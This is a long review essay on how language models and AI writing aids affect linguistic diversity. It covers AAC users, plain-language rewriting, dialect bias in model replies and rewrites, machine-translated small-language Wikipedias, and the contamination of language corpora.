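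Jokes are a harder test because they depend on timing and personality. Weinberg and colleagues interviewed seven AAC users and then had five try four programs that followed a conversation and suggested funny remarks. Some programs let the user choose which part of the conversation to joke about, and one was fully automatic. Two participants liked the automatic program best because it was simple. One of them, asked for her opinion of pineapple on pizza, answered with the model's suggestion that it was "like a funky dance party in your mouth". She said the suggestions matched her intentions "and also influenced it". Another participant asked the automatic program for new jokes at least 24 times, used three of them after editing, and otherwise typed their own.

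These staged conversations involved very few people, so they show how differently AAC users behave from one another but little about what is typical. They also complicate the comparison with human text, because a model's joke replaces something personal if the user would otherwise have told their own, but even a stock joke adds to what people hear from that user if they would otherwise have said nothing.

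### A model trained on one person's words

In Thejaswi and colleagues' mathematical model, writers whose personal chatbots learn only from their own text keep their styles completely. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach in practice in *I, Robot?*. Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC for over a decade, recorded the 19,764 messages he typed in face-to-face conversations over seven months. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on most of this text, and he then used its suggestions for three months.

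A model trained on one man's own text picked up his mixture of English and Argentine Spanish. It suggested the slang "che boludo" when he met old classmates, and it used his own words "basically" and "stuff" to explain knishes to a colleague. By contrast, the general-purpose autocomplete that Agarwal and colleagues tested suggested pizza and Christmas to Indian writers. Training on a person's own text can therefore change a model's cultural defaults.

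But the messages used to train the model were an incomplete record of how Weinberg talks, and more polite than what his friends hear. Knowing that the app stored his words, he swore less and made fewer dark jokes. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbor. The team also filtered out 269 messages for offensive language, partly because he didn't want a model to swear on his behalf.

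He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, about 2%, and most often took a single word. He averaged 42 words a minute in those messages and 31 in the others, but the speeds varied enormously and he chose when to accept, so the suggestions may not explain the difference. He noticed that the model steered conversations towards familiar subjects and vocabulary. It also brought up his religious background when that was irrelevant. One friend said they now wondered whether he or the AI was talking.

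Weinberg uses a full keyboard and types quickly for an AAC user. Someone who manages 2 words a minute would take longer to correct a suggestion and has much more reason to accept one that is nearly right, so they would probably rely on the model more. *SocializeChat* (2025), which describes a system that draws suggestions from a user's memories, cites research in which AI wording made people close to the user feel insulted. Users then have to keep editing, which is tiring for anyone with a motor impairment.

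Frisch and colleagues argue that words per minute is too narrow a measure of success. They suggest also scoring whether a message keeps the intended meaning, and recording when users accept a phrase that is only close enough. Recording those compromises matters more for linguistic diversity. If an Irish user wants to say "I'm after making soda bread" but accepts "I have just made soda bread", a score based on meaning would count that as a complete success.

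Weinberg and colleagues report that AAC users and practitioners fear AI will make users' voices alike. None of these studies tested this by comparing many users' messages with and without suggestions. Speaking devices, at least, already sounded alike before they offered AI suggestions. Weinberg stopped using one partly because it offered only Mexican and European Spanish accents, which made him feel like an outsider among his Argentine friends. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), a survey of 53 AAC users, examines how well synthetic voices reflect their cultural and linguistic identities, and reports that personalizing a voice is still difficult in practice. Newer software may help by building a voice from a person's old recordings or blending other people's voices to produce a particular accent.

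### Plain language

Some readers benefit from uniform text. Easy Read is a format for people with intellectual disabilities that uses simple words, short content, a clear layout and pictures. *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, a systematic review, notes that guidelines differ on what the format requires, so the quality of the texts varies considerably. A language model that consistently followed one good set of rules could be an improvement.

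One study of machine-written text about kidney transplants shows how much the request matters. *AI-generated explanations in kidney transplantation* uses the Flesch score, which rises as text becomes easier:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

With the researchers' first prompt, the explanations had an average readability score of 23.6, which is very difficult. When the prompt asked for an eighth-grade reading level or lower, the average rose to 62.4, which is standard. The standard deviation fell from 23.4 to 7.5, so the explanations also became much more alike in difficulty, a form of homogenization that most patients would welcome.

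Readability formulas don't measure whether a text is accurate or whether readers understand it, so researchers also have to check the facts and test readers. For example, "take two pills" and "take ten pills" get the same Flesch score. *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* reports that the rewritten letters lost no clinical information and contained nothing invented. But their average length grew from 244 words to 348, and scores on four of five readability formulas did not change significantly.

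Comprehension tests are more encouraging. In Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either original or simplified texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The share of correct answers was 3.9 percentage points higher among those who read the simplified version. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, members of the public and healthcare students both understood the AI version better.

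None of those studies was designed for disabled readers. Säuberli, Deilen and Holzknecht (2024), in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, had people with and without intellectual disabilities read German texts on a tablet, some original, some simplified by software and some simplified by people. The researchers recorded comprehension answers, difficulty ratings, response times and reading speeds. The results depended on the group of readers and on whether a person or software had simplified the text. For readers with intellectual disabilities, the comprehension questions were the most reliable measure. A gain among general readers, or a high rating from an expert, is therefore weak evidence that a text helps the people who most need simplified text.

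Mistakes are also more serious for these readers. When researchers asked Claude Haiku only to fix a student's grammar, it reversed the student's reasoning, and a reader who depends on a simplified version may be unable to spot such a change. In focus groups that Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held for *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, disabled people described checking a chatbot's answers with relatives, doctors or a second program. One participant said that people with little energy may have to skip the check.

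Simplifying a text doesn't have to reduce linguistic diversity if the original stays available, because the simplified text is then an extra version for people who couldn't use the original.

### Why recent models can be hard to read

A model's ordinary prose may be moving away from plain language. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features that psychologists have linked to difficult reading:

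| Feature | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote |
| Noun used as a verb | calendar it | put it in your calendar |
| Thing doing what people or animals do | this asymmetry bites | this asymmetry causes a problem |
| Three or more nouns in a row | horror movie soundtrack generator | program that makes soundtracks for horror movies |
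| Linked words far apart | the dog that my aunt had brought barked | my aunt had brought a dog, and it barked |
| Rare combinations of words | reader-patience budget | how long a reader will keep going |

Some constructions can be good English, and even save words, but still be hard to follow. When other words separate "the dog" from "barked", the reader has to hold the subject in memory until the verb arrives. A stack of nouns can also be ambiguous. The headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" could mean that the squad helped someone a dog had bitten, or that it helped a dog bite someone.

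Clark and colleagues tested 14 models. Nine were large recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and five were small open models. The researchers collected 120 chats in which another model played the user, 45 software debugging sessions, and 980 essays. They compared these with film and television subtitles, posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and 2,934 highly graded essays by American school students on the same assignments.

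All nine large models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often described things as acting like living creatures. In conversation, most also left longer gaps between linked words, stacked more nouns together and left "that" out of more clauses. The first two findings rest mainly on the essays, because the study had no matching human figures for chat or coding.

To check that the subject matter wasn't causing these features, they had software translate each sentence into Japanese and back. If a feature disappeared while the meaning stayed the same, it came from the model's wording, not the subject matter. Most of the features became rarer, especially in chat and coding. Translation software favors common wordings, so it would remove some unusual phrases from any text. But the Llama models' text changed much less, so the software can't explain the whole effect.

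Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on mathematics and code, where a model earns a reward for a correct answer whether or not a person could follow it. If space is also limited, the model has a reason to compress its language. They tested the idea by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn lists of facts into sentences, with this reward:

reward = 1 if the sentence is correct and well formed, otherwise 0, minus penalty × number of tokens

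With a penalty of 0.03 per token, a correct sentence of nine tokens scores 0.73. Adding an optional "that" lowers the score to 0.70, so the shorter version always scores higher. People sometimes include "that" and sometimes omit it, and they tend to keep it when the next words are hard to predict. The trained model dropped it more than 98% of the time at every penalty above zero. Pressure to be brief can therefore remove variety as well as clarity.

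The usual penalty for drifting from earlier behavior limits the change. In theory, when both versions are correct,

new odds of the short version = old odds × e^(length penalty × tokens saved ÷ drift penalty)

With a length penalty of 0.03 and a drift penalty of 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds of choosing the shorter wording by about 2.1, so an even choice becomes 68% to 32%. Raising the length penalty to 0.1 makes it 92% to 8%.

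The habit also spread to sentences not covered in training, such as "sure the door was locked" instead of "sure that the door was locked". It hardly spread to other kinds of choice, as only one of four unrelated pairs shifted (towards "the old house's roof" and away from "the roof of the old house"), and only without a drift penalty. The experiment shows that a length penalty can have this effect, but the researchers couldn't observe how companies train their large models. The trend is also reversible, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of the difficult features.

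The researchers inferred the texts' difficulty from earlier research on reading and did not test how well people understood them. People with memory or reading impairments seem likely to struggle most, but this is also an untested inference.

### Writing that passes as standard

Disabled people also use models to change how they come across. Johnson and colleagues held seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, 17 of whom already used generative AI. Eight participants were neurodivergent and five were deaf or hard of hearing. A professor had shouted at Lex, a neurodivergent participant, over an "unprofessional" email. Lex now writes messages naturally and asks ChatGPT to make them professional. Alexander, who is dyslexic and African American, writes as he speaks, with slang, abbreviations and fragments. He liked getting Standard American English back because the chatbot understood him without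 making him change how he wrote first.

For these two participants, standardization is the benefit. Others feared losing their own voice, and the researchers see Lex's need for the tool as a result of prejudice. Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied their own heavy use of AI in *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"*. According to Johnson and colleagues, masking, or hiding neurodivergent traits to fit in, was central to that use.

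Other people may be worse off too. If every neurodivergent student sends polished emails, professors see fewer unpolished ones and may become less tolerant of them. This would be the "price of monoculture" from Thejaswi and colleagues' model, but it is a conjecture that focus groups can't test.

Jasmine, whose main language is American Sign Language, would like to sign to a chatbot and get English back, but the tools she knows are designed for speech or typing, so she avoids them. She feels that they favor English, her second language, over ASL.

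### Rebuilding speech after a stroke

Aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke or other brain damage, affects about 41% of stroke survivors in the UK. People with aphasia may know what they mean but be unable to find the words. *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that records a person's broken speech and uses a model to turn it into a fluent sentence. In the full design, the user chooses or edits a version before the phone speaks it.

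Four people with aphasia and one carer tried the tool by answering eight questions about booking a holiday. The people with aphasia gave it an average usability score of 75 out of 100, and a score above 70 is considered acceptable. The carer hoped it would let her husband order a meal without her. The speech therapists who saw it were more cautious, and one worried about giving people false hope. Users and clinicians wanted it to be faster and more accurate.

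The users can't produce the sentences they want to say, so they lose little when a model writes for them in fluent standard English. Accuracy matters more, because a wrong guess makes them appear to say something they didn't mean, and some people with aphasia can't read well enough to catch it. The team tested 12 smaller models that could run faster, and those with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) often invented content.

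### Language as a sign of illness

Clinicians learn about patients from how patients use language. Sourati and colleagues warn that uniform writing could make depression or suicidal thoughts harder to notice, and so delay treatment. Their rewriting experiments examined traits such as age and personality but did not test whether a rewrite hides an illness from a clinician.

Many assessments don't rely on text that a model could polish. A speech therapist on the R-SPEAK team rated each participant's aphasia by listening to a recording of the interview, so a chatbot wouldn't have affected the rating. The warning applies better to writing done outside tests, such as messages to a doctor or posts that software scans for signs of distress. To measure the harm, researchers would have to give clinicians or software the original and polished versions of such writing and compare how many warning signs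 they missed in each.

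## Cultural preservation: dialects, small languages and the written record

Disabled people who use chatbots mostly want to be understood, and standard wording often helps. Communities that speak a dialect or a small language also want to keep their own forms in use and on record. A model can hinder this by replacing those forms or by filling the record with poor imitations of them.

### Replies to people who write in dialect

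Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, tested ten varieties of English. They sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each, such as letters and texts, and asked it to reply. They then counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and in the replies:

| Variety | Share retained | Features in replies | Features in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
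| Standard American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 | 26 |
| African American | 3% | 2 | 63 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 | 51 |

(Two people counted, and the table averages their counts. Scottish and Singaporean English each kept 3%.)

The table covers replies rather than rewrites, and someone from Boston would also answer an Irish letter in American English. So it mostly shows that GPT-3.5 defaulted to something close to Standard American English, whichever variety the message used. Even the British features in its replies were largely ones that American English shares. The non-standard features it kept were mostly words repeated from the message, such as "nyama choma", Kenyan grilled meat. Spelling followed the same pattern. About 59% of the Indian messages used British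 spelling, compared with 9% of the replies to them.

Native speakers then rated the replies. They scored replies to the other eight varieties 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than replies to the two standard varieties, but also found them about 10% more respectful. Telling the model to match the writer's style didn't solve the problem. With that instruction, GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension of the messages than GPT-3.5's, but raters found them 18% more stereotyping. One Singaporean described the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply as "slightly cringeworthy". Most of the raters lived in Europe or North America, so people in Lagos or Kingston might have judged the replies differently.

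In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied what language models infer about people from their dialect. They showed models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English and asked for judgments about the writer, a method called matched guise probing. The models' judgments about employability and criminality were prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even in models whose training had reduced open racial bias.

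In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) used sentences from seven regional dialects and found bias against dialect speakers in every model they tested. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it the dialect did. These results give dialect speakers a reason to write in standard German whenever a model might read their text.

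### Newer models and real dialect

The models in the 2024 studies are old, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar default in six open models. Researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,495 tweets by African American users into Standard American English, and kept the 17,479 that translated without problems. They split each tweet and its translation into an opening and a continuation, then checked which continuation each model favored. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

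One of their measures compares probabilities. P(standard | dialect) is the probability that the model gives to the standard continuation after a dialect opening, and so on:

score = [log P(standard | standard) − log P(dialect | standard)] − [log P(dialect | dialect) − log P(standard | dialect)]

A model scores 0 if it keeps to the writer's variety equally well after standard and dialect openings. If it makes the standard continuation 20 times as likely as the dialect one after a standard opening, and still 5 times as likely after a dialect opening, it scores ln 20 + ln 5, or about 4.6. All six models scored above 0, and scores were highest for text with a negative construction such as "ain't nobody".

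Gemma 3 seemed to be an exception when the models had to pick between two continuations. After a dialect opening, it picked the dialect continuation 63.4% of the time. But on the 2,000 pairs the researchers set aside for a later test, it did so only 42.9% of the time, so the exception may not be reliable.

The comparison also has a problem, because people wrote the dialect continuations and Gemini wrote the standard ones. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to machine-written text, so some of the apparent preference for standard English could be a preference for Gemini's prose. The researchers also had Gemini translate the standard versions back into dialect, but they used those texts to check sentiment judgments, not to test for this effect.

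The default can be changed without retraining. The researchers recorded the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) for 7,000 pairs of openings and averaged the difference between dialect and standard. They then added a multiple of that average to the activations at four layers as each model ran. With this change, the models picked the dialect continuation for 50% to 66% of dialect openings, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points. Three native speakers on the research team, who didn't know which model had written each text, judged the altered model's text the better match for the dialect in 73% of 200 cases and the ordinary model's in 10%. They called 35% of the ordinary model's continuations exaggerated, compared with 5% of the altered model's.

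A model can therefore generally avoid a dialect but exaggerate it when it does use it. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), whose contributors study the varieties of English around the world, makes the same complaint.

### What "more professional" removes

A model affects a community's forms of language more directly when it rewrites people's text than when it replies to them, because the rewritten text goes out under the writer's name. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models rewrite 1,490 emails, news articles and social media posts, mostly in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English, and looked for 108 regional markers. For example, the Indian English sentence "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly".

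When the request was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed markers at these rates:

| Kind of marker | Example | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "do the needful" | 37.1% |
| All markers | | 53.1% |

The woman in Pune who opened her piece about pickles with a long courtesy would probably lose the courtesy first.

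Navneet and colleagues' headline figure is much lower, at 10.26%, partly because it averages over texts and includes gentler requests. The paper's statistical tests also cover all 1,490 texts, which suggests that texts with no markers were included in the average as if they had lost nothing. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who does write "kindly".

Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" cut the average loss by 29%, from 0.116 to 0.082. But a request only to improve clarity and grammar cut it to 0.093, so most of the improvement came from dropping the word "professional" from the prompt. Under the preservation request, Mistral 7B also more often kept a word that lost some of its meaning, such as a "kindly" that no longer signals respect for a superior. No speakers of these varieties judged the results, so it isn't known how much of the loss they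 would mind.

### Correction and choice

A Nigerian manager who chooses to write a contract in standard English may produce the same text as one whose email software changes the wording unasked, but only the first made the decision. A writer has a real choice if they know what the model will change, can refuse, and won't suffer for refusing. Alexander, the dyslexic man who wrote in his own English and asked a chatbot for the standard form, met at least the first two conditions.

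Surveys suggest that many dialect speakers want this kind of control. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which English a model should use in seven situations. Most wanted either mainstream American English or a way to switch between it and African American English. They preferred mainstream English for email and were more willing to let the software detect and follow their dialect in text messages. Sandoval and colleagues note that discrimination at work and school has made many Black Americans cautious about using African American English outside personal settings. The preference for mainstream English in email may therefore be partly a response to employers' prejudice, in which case it would fail the third condition.

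Giving people the option also requires models that can write the dialect properly, and the evidence conflicts on whether they can. In the same study, 228 Black Americans rated passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They found those from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech, and did not find them mocking. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and found that they didn't use the dialect's grammar as native speakers do.

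Sandoval and colleagues gave the models between two and five real examples each time, which probably helped. The two methods also detect different faults. A reader can find every passage convincing even though the model overuses one construction across all of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) presents a test that covers both, using 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. It measures how often a model uses the dialect's features, how much its turns repeat one another, and whether each turn suits the conversation.

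### The translation loop in small languages

Dialect speakers at least share a language that models write fluently. In a small language, the model's text may be nonsense, and that can set off a loop:

1. A company adds the language to its translation software although little text exists to train on. Google Translate added Greenlandic in June 2024.
2. People who can't read the language use the software to publish pages, some of them on Wikipedia, where a small edition has few editors to catch mistakes.
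3. Developers collect text from the web to train new models, and these pages may be a large share of everything online in that language.
4. The next model learns the mistakes as if speakers had made them.
5. People use that model to publish more pages.

A rough calculation shows why size matters. Suppose a translator gets a share b of its sentences wrong because it has too little to learn from, and its output makes up a share m of the text that trains its successor. If the successor copies every mistake it reads and adds its own at the same rate,

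new error rate = m × old error rate + (1 − m × old error rate) × b

If a model's own error rate is 20% and 80% of its training text is machine-written, the error rate rises from 20% to 33%, then 41%, over successive generations of models, and settles at about 56%. If only 5% of the text is machine-written, it settles at about 21%. Real models don't copy every mistake, so the calculation exaggerates the danger. But it shows how a few thousand bad pages, which would make little difference among the billions in English, could do real damage in Greenlandic.

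There is good evidence for the early steps. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's audit of the Inuktitut edition found that this was true of more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences. These estimates come from people who already suspected a problem, but who know the languages and had read the pages.

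On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia and move what remained to the Incubator, where volunteers build new editions. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a repost of the decision, gives the reasons. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation tools, and later Google Translate, had produced text that could misrepresent the language, and the one active administrator had to keep deleting it.

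The stated reasons for the decision include the machine translations and the lack of a community, which seems likely to have made those translations possible. The decision doesn't show that the bad pages made any machine translator worse. Proving that would require training the same model with and without the pages and testing both versions with native speakers.

### How common machine-written text is in different languages

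Across the web as a whole, machine-written text is about half as common on pages with no English (17.0%) as on English-only pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the gap grew from 0.6 percentage points in early 2023 to 6.5 in January 2025 and 15.8 in August 2026.

The 17.0% figure pools every language other than English, and pages in the large ones probably dominate it, so it isn't reassuring for small languages. Detection is also weaker outside English. One of the two detectors caught only 15% of machine-written text in a test of other languages, so the researchers used it only for English. Their benchmark for the remaining detector covered nine languages. Nobody has a comparable estimate for languages such as Greenlandic or Inuktitut, and the volunteers' figures for African languages suggest the share could be far above 17%.

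### What speakers build themselves

Small languages can have a healthy Wikipedia, and for Inari Sámi and Nawat, committed contributors mattered more than the number of speakers. Inari Sámi has a few hundred speakers in northern Finland, far fewer than Greenlandic. According to Wikimedia Norge's *From the incubator to the world* (2020), seven or eight people built its edition, one of whom wrote for it every day from February 2020, and it won approval that year. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the Nawat edition, in El Salvador, spent 16 years in the Incubator. It lay dormant for much of that time, until a group revived it by organizing the community and training people to edit. It became an official edition in January 2026.

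Communities can also use AI on text and speech they already have. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked the public to record themselves reading aloud and used the recordings to train speech recognition for te reo Māori. Nvidia, whose software the broadcaster used, reported in 2024 that the system transcribed Māori with 92% accuracy, and speech mixing Māori and English with 82%. At 92%, a transcript has about eight errors in every hundred words, and correcting them is usually quicker than typing the whole thing. The time saved can determine whether an archive of old interviews becomes searchable.

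This use avoids most of the dangers of the translation loop, because the model writes down the speakers' own words and the community can check the result. An error can still enter the record if nobody checks. Developers across the Inuit regions of Canada are pursuing similar projects. In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026), they say that Inuktitut language technology must remain in the community's hands to guard against malicious uses of AI.

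### Older causes of language loss

Almost half of the world's 7,168 living languages are endangered, according to the database Ethnologue, as cited in *Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) help or hinder the survival of minority languages* (Islands Business, 2026). Chatbots can't have caused much of this. A language usually becomes endangered over generations, as parents stop speaking it to their children because schools, employers and officials use another one.

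These pressures are strong in Greenland even though Greenlandic has official status. Sermitsiaq's *10 uddannelser kan gennemføres på grønlandsk alene* (2026) reports, citing a minister's answer to an opposition party, that people who speak only Greenlandic can complete just ten education programs. Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that places reserved for Greenlanders in Danish higher education widen their opportunities but also reinforce Danish as the language of advancement. Greenlanders may use either language in court, but legal documents are often in Danish and the translations are inconsistent.

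A student choosing a degree directly faces pressure to switch to a bigger language, whereas few Greenlanders ever read the Greenlandic Wikipedia. So far, AI seems to have added little to the older causes of language loss. Its effect could grow if people do more of their work and schooling through assistants that only function well in big languages, which would give them another reason to switch. AI could also reduce the pressure, for example by translating court documents reliably. No study has measured how either effect changes the number of parents who pass a language on.

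### What future researchers will find

Linguists and historians work from whatever survives, and they usually treat a text as evidence of how people wrote at the time. If a corpus mixes human and machine text, the frequency of any word or construction in it is

rate in the corpus = (1 − m) × people's rate + m × models' rate

where m is the machine-written share. Suppose "I'm after making" and similar phrases occurred 18 times per million words in Irish web pages before 2022 and 12 times per million in 2026, and that models never use them. If a third of the later text is machine-written, people's own rate is 12 ÷ ⅔, or 18, and nothing has changed. If a tenth is, the rate is 13.3, and people have dropped about a quarter of their uses. Estimates for English web pages run from a tenth to a third, so a historian couldn't say which happened.

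Words that models overuse cause the opposite error. When continuing texts written by people, GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did. If 1% of a corpus came from a model that used the word at that rate, "tapestry" would look about 2.5 times as common as it is in human writing.

In September 2024 Robyn Speer announced an end to updates of wordfreq, a software library that reports how common words are in dozens of languages. Speer wrote that generative AI had polluted the data and that nobody had reliable information about how people have used language since 2021. The web had always contained spam, but Speer had found it manageable and often easy to identify. Speer also explained that Twitter and Reddit, which had supplied conversational text, had closed off their data or begun charging for it.

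Filtering out machine-written text with detectors is only a partial remedy. Early detectors wrongly flagged most essays by second-language writers, so a corpus cleaned that way could lose genuine writing from the people whose English is most distinctive. Machine rewriting also leaves a selective record. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* found that it removed many of the traces that Chinese leaves in English but kept the most distinctive ones, which could make Chinese authors' English look more stereotyped than it was.

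Labels are a better safeguard, as the collection of African American tweets shows. For each real tweet it contains two texts by Gemini, a standard English version and a translation back into African American English, so two-thirds of its texts are machine-written. The labels make the collection useful to researchers today, but if someone copied the texts without them, a later linguist could mistake Gemini's imitations for real African American English.

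The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs a website that lists collections of text from before chatbots, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. He named it after low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear tests and which physicists value because it isn't contaminated by fallout. Older text can't document the slang of 2026 or how people's language changes in response to models. Recorded interviews, such as those in the Corpus of Regional African American Language that De Timmerman and colleagues used, can fill part of that gap if people keep making them. Speakers may use words they picked up from a chatbot, but those words are then part of how they talk.

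### Wikipedia's rule

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to copy-edit their own writing and to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages. The rule matters beyond the site because developers rely heavily on Wikipedia for training text.

The copy-editing exception may allow more machine rewriting than its wording suggests. Models told to make only minimal edits to students' essays still made large changes. The translation exception covers articles translated into English, where many editors can check them. It does not cover translations into small editions, which mostly receive articles from English and have few people to read them.

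Enforcement depends on volunteers and imperfect software. In September 2026 English Wikipedia turned on a tool that warns people when they paste in text carrying a chatbot's hidden metadata, and the other language editions followed in October. The tool can't detect text that has been retyped or stripped of that metadata. In a small edition, the warning may be the only check, and the person who sees it may not know the language well enough to judge the text.

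## Whether uniformity is a loss and whether it can be avoided

Wikipedia's editors can limit machine-written text because they run the site together. No comparable group governs letters, essays and web pages in general, so any correction has to come from readers, writers or the companies that build the models. The argument's fifth premise is that none of them will make up for the lost variety. That premise matters only for losses that somebody would want to reverse, and some uniformity is useful.

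### Which kinds of uniformity people might want

A pharmacist who reads "twice daily" needs the phrase to mean the same thing whoever wrote it. Shared forms save readers effort and help people whose writing might otherwise be dismissed. A newcomer who learns one standard can write to anyone.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured some of this help. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit the result. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI-assisted versions scored 9.5 points higher for clarity and 23.4 points higher for informativeness. The odds that a reader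 took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high.

People whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained 18.3 points in confidence ratings, while people who already sounded confident gained 2.6. The standard deviation of the ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5. The ratings became more uniform, but much of that change came from raising the lowest scores.

In the same experiment, writers seemed 9.6 points more optimistic, 3.7 points less angry and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions when they used AI. Readers' impressions of different writers also grew more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities they rated. Readers lose information as a result, so a councillor reading letters about a new bypass would find it harder to tell furious writers from those who only have doubts. Most of the writers told Röttger and colleagues that they did not want a model to alter how their politics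 or emotions came across.

People also use language to show where they belong, and new forms begin as departures from standard usage. The Irish English "I'm after making" was once new, and it might not have lasted if software had corrected it in every letter. Sourati and colleagues add that groups whose members think differently are better at solving problems together. That argument is stronger for ideas than for grammar, since two people can use the same grammar and still disagree about how to solve a problem.

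The two sides could agree on a good deal. Someone who values variety can still want uniform spelling and drug labels, and someone who values shared norms has no need for identical wedding speeches. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* describes convergence on efficient computer programs as a benefit and a narrower range of opinions as a danger. The hard cases are texts that have to be clear and also tell the reader about the writer, such as job applications, college essays and letters to a politician.

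### What print, schools and television did

Printers and dictionaries made English spelling nearly uniform, but they had much less effect on speech. A Glaswegian who spells "water" like everyone else may still replace the "t" with a glottal stop, the catch in the throat in "uh-oh". Standardization still did harm. Stuart-Smith (2017), in *Bridging the gap(s)*, notes that Scottish children learn to read through Scottish Standard English and often learn at the same time to look down on their local forms.

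School grammars and style guides affect how people build sentences. A writer can choose "the bread which she baked", "the bread that she baked" or "the bread she baked". Hinrichs and Szmrecsanyi, in *Which-hunting and the Standard English relative clause*, examined 17,299 clauses of this kind in written English from the 1960s onwards. Writers moved in large numbers from "which" to "that", as guides such as Strunk and White's recommend, and Americans led the change. But "that" is also less formal, and written English was becoming more casual anyway, so the guides probably sped up a change that had other causes. The form with no linking word was unaffected. A language model applies many such preferences at once, including some that no style guide lists.

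In NPR's *American Accent Undergoing Great Vowel Shift* (2006), the linguist William Labov said that regional dialects in the United States were growing more different and that the mass media had no effect on everyday speech. Chambers likewise writes in *Talk the Talk?* that linguists had searched in vain for evidence that television changes how people talk. Both accounts contradict the expectation that radio and television would standardize accents as print had standardized spelling.

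Younger Americans no longer fit Labov's description so well. Renwick, Stanley and colleagues (2023), in *Boomer Peak or Gen X Cliff?*, measured the vowels of 135 White Georgians from seven generations. The Southern Vowel Shift, which makes "ride" sound something like "rahd", was strongest among Baby Boomers, the generation Labov's dialect atlas had relied on heavily. The shift declined quickly from Generation X onwards, as younger people took up a pattern found across much of North America. Stanley, Nesbitt and Renwick (2024), in *Movement, Economy, Orientation*, list similar reversals in Cincinnati, Philadelphia, Michigan and Raleigh.

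Migration is a more likely explanation for this than television, because Baby Boomers and Generation X both grew up with television. Few people moved to Georgia before the 1960s, but by the 1980s it was one of the most popular destinations in the country, so children there grew up hearing many accents face to face. Attitudes may matter too. According to *From an indicator to a marker*, people in Michigan rated their own region's traditional accent as nasal, and when they heard it from a young speaker they also judged it uneducated. Something similar could happen in writing if people come to expect educated writers to produce polished machine prose.

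The best evidence that television can affect speech comes from Glasgow. In *Television can also be a factor in language change*, Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues studied features associated with London speech, such as "fink" for "think" and a vowel in place of the "l" in "milk". They recorded 36 adolescents and 12 adults from one working-class district and asked about their friends, leisure and viewing. The position of the sound in the word best predicted the use of these forms, followed by the speaker's social practices and then by strong emotional engagement with *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London. Contact with friends and relatives in England was a weaker predictor.

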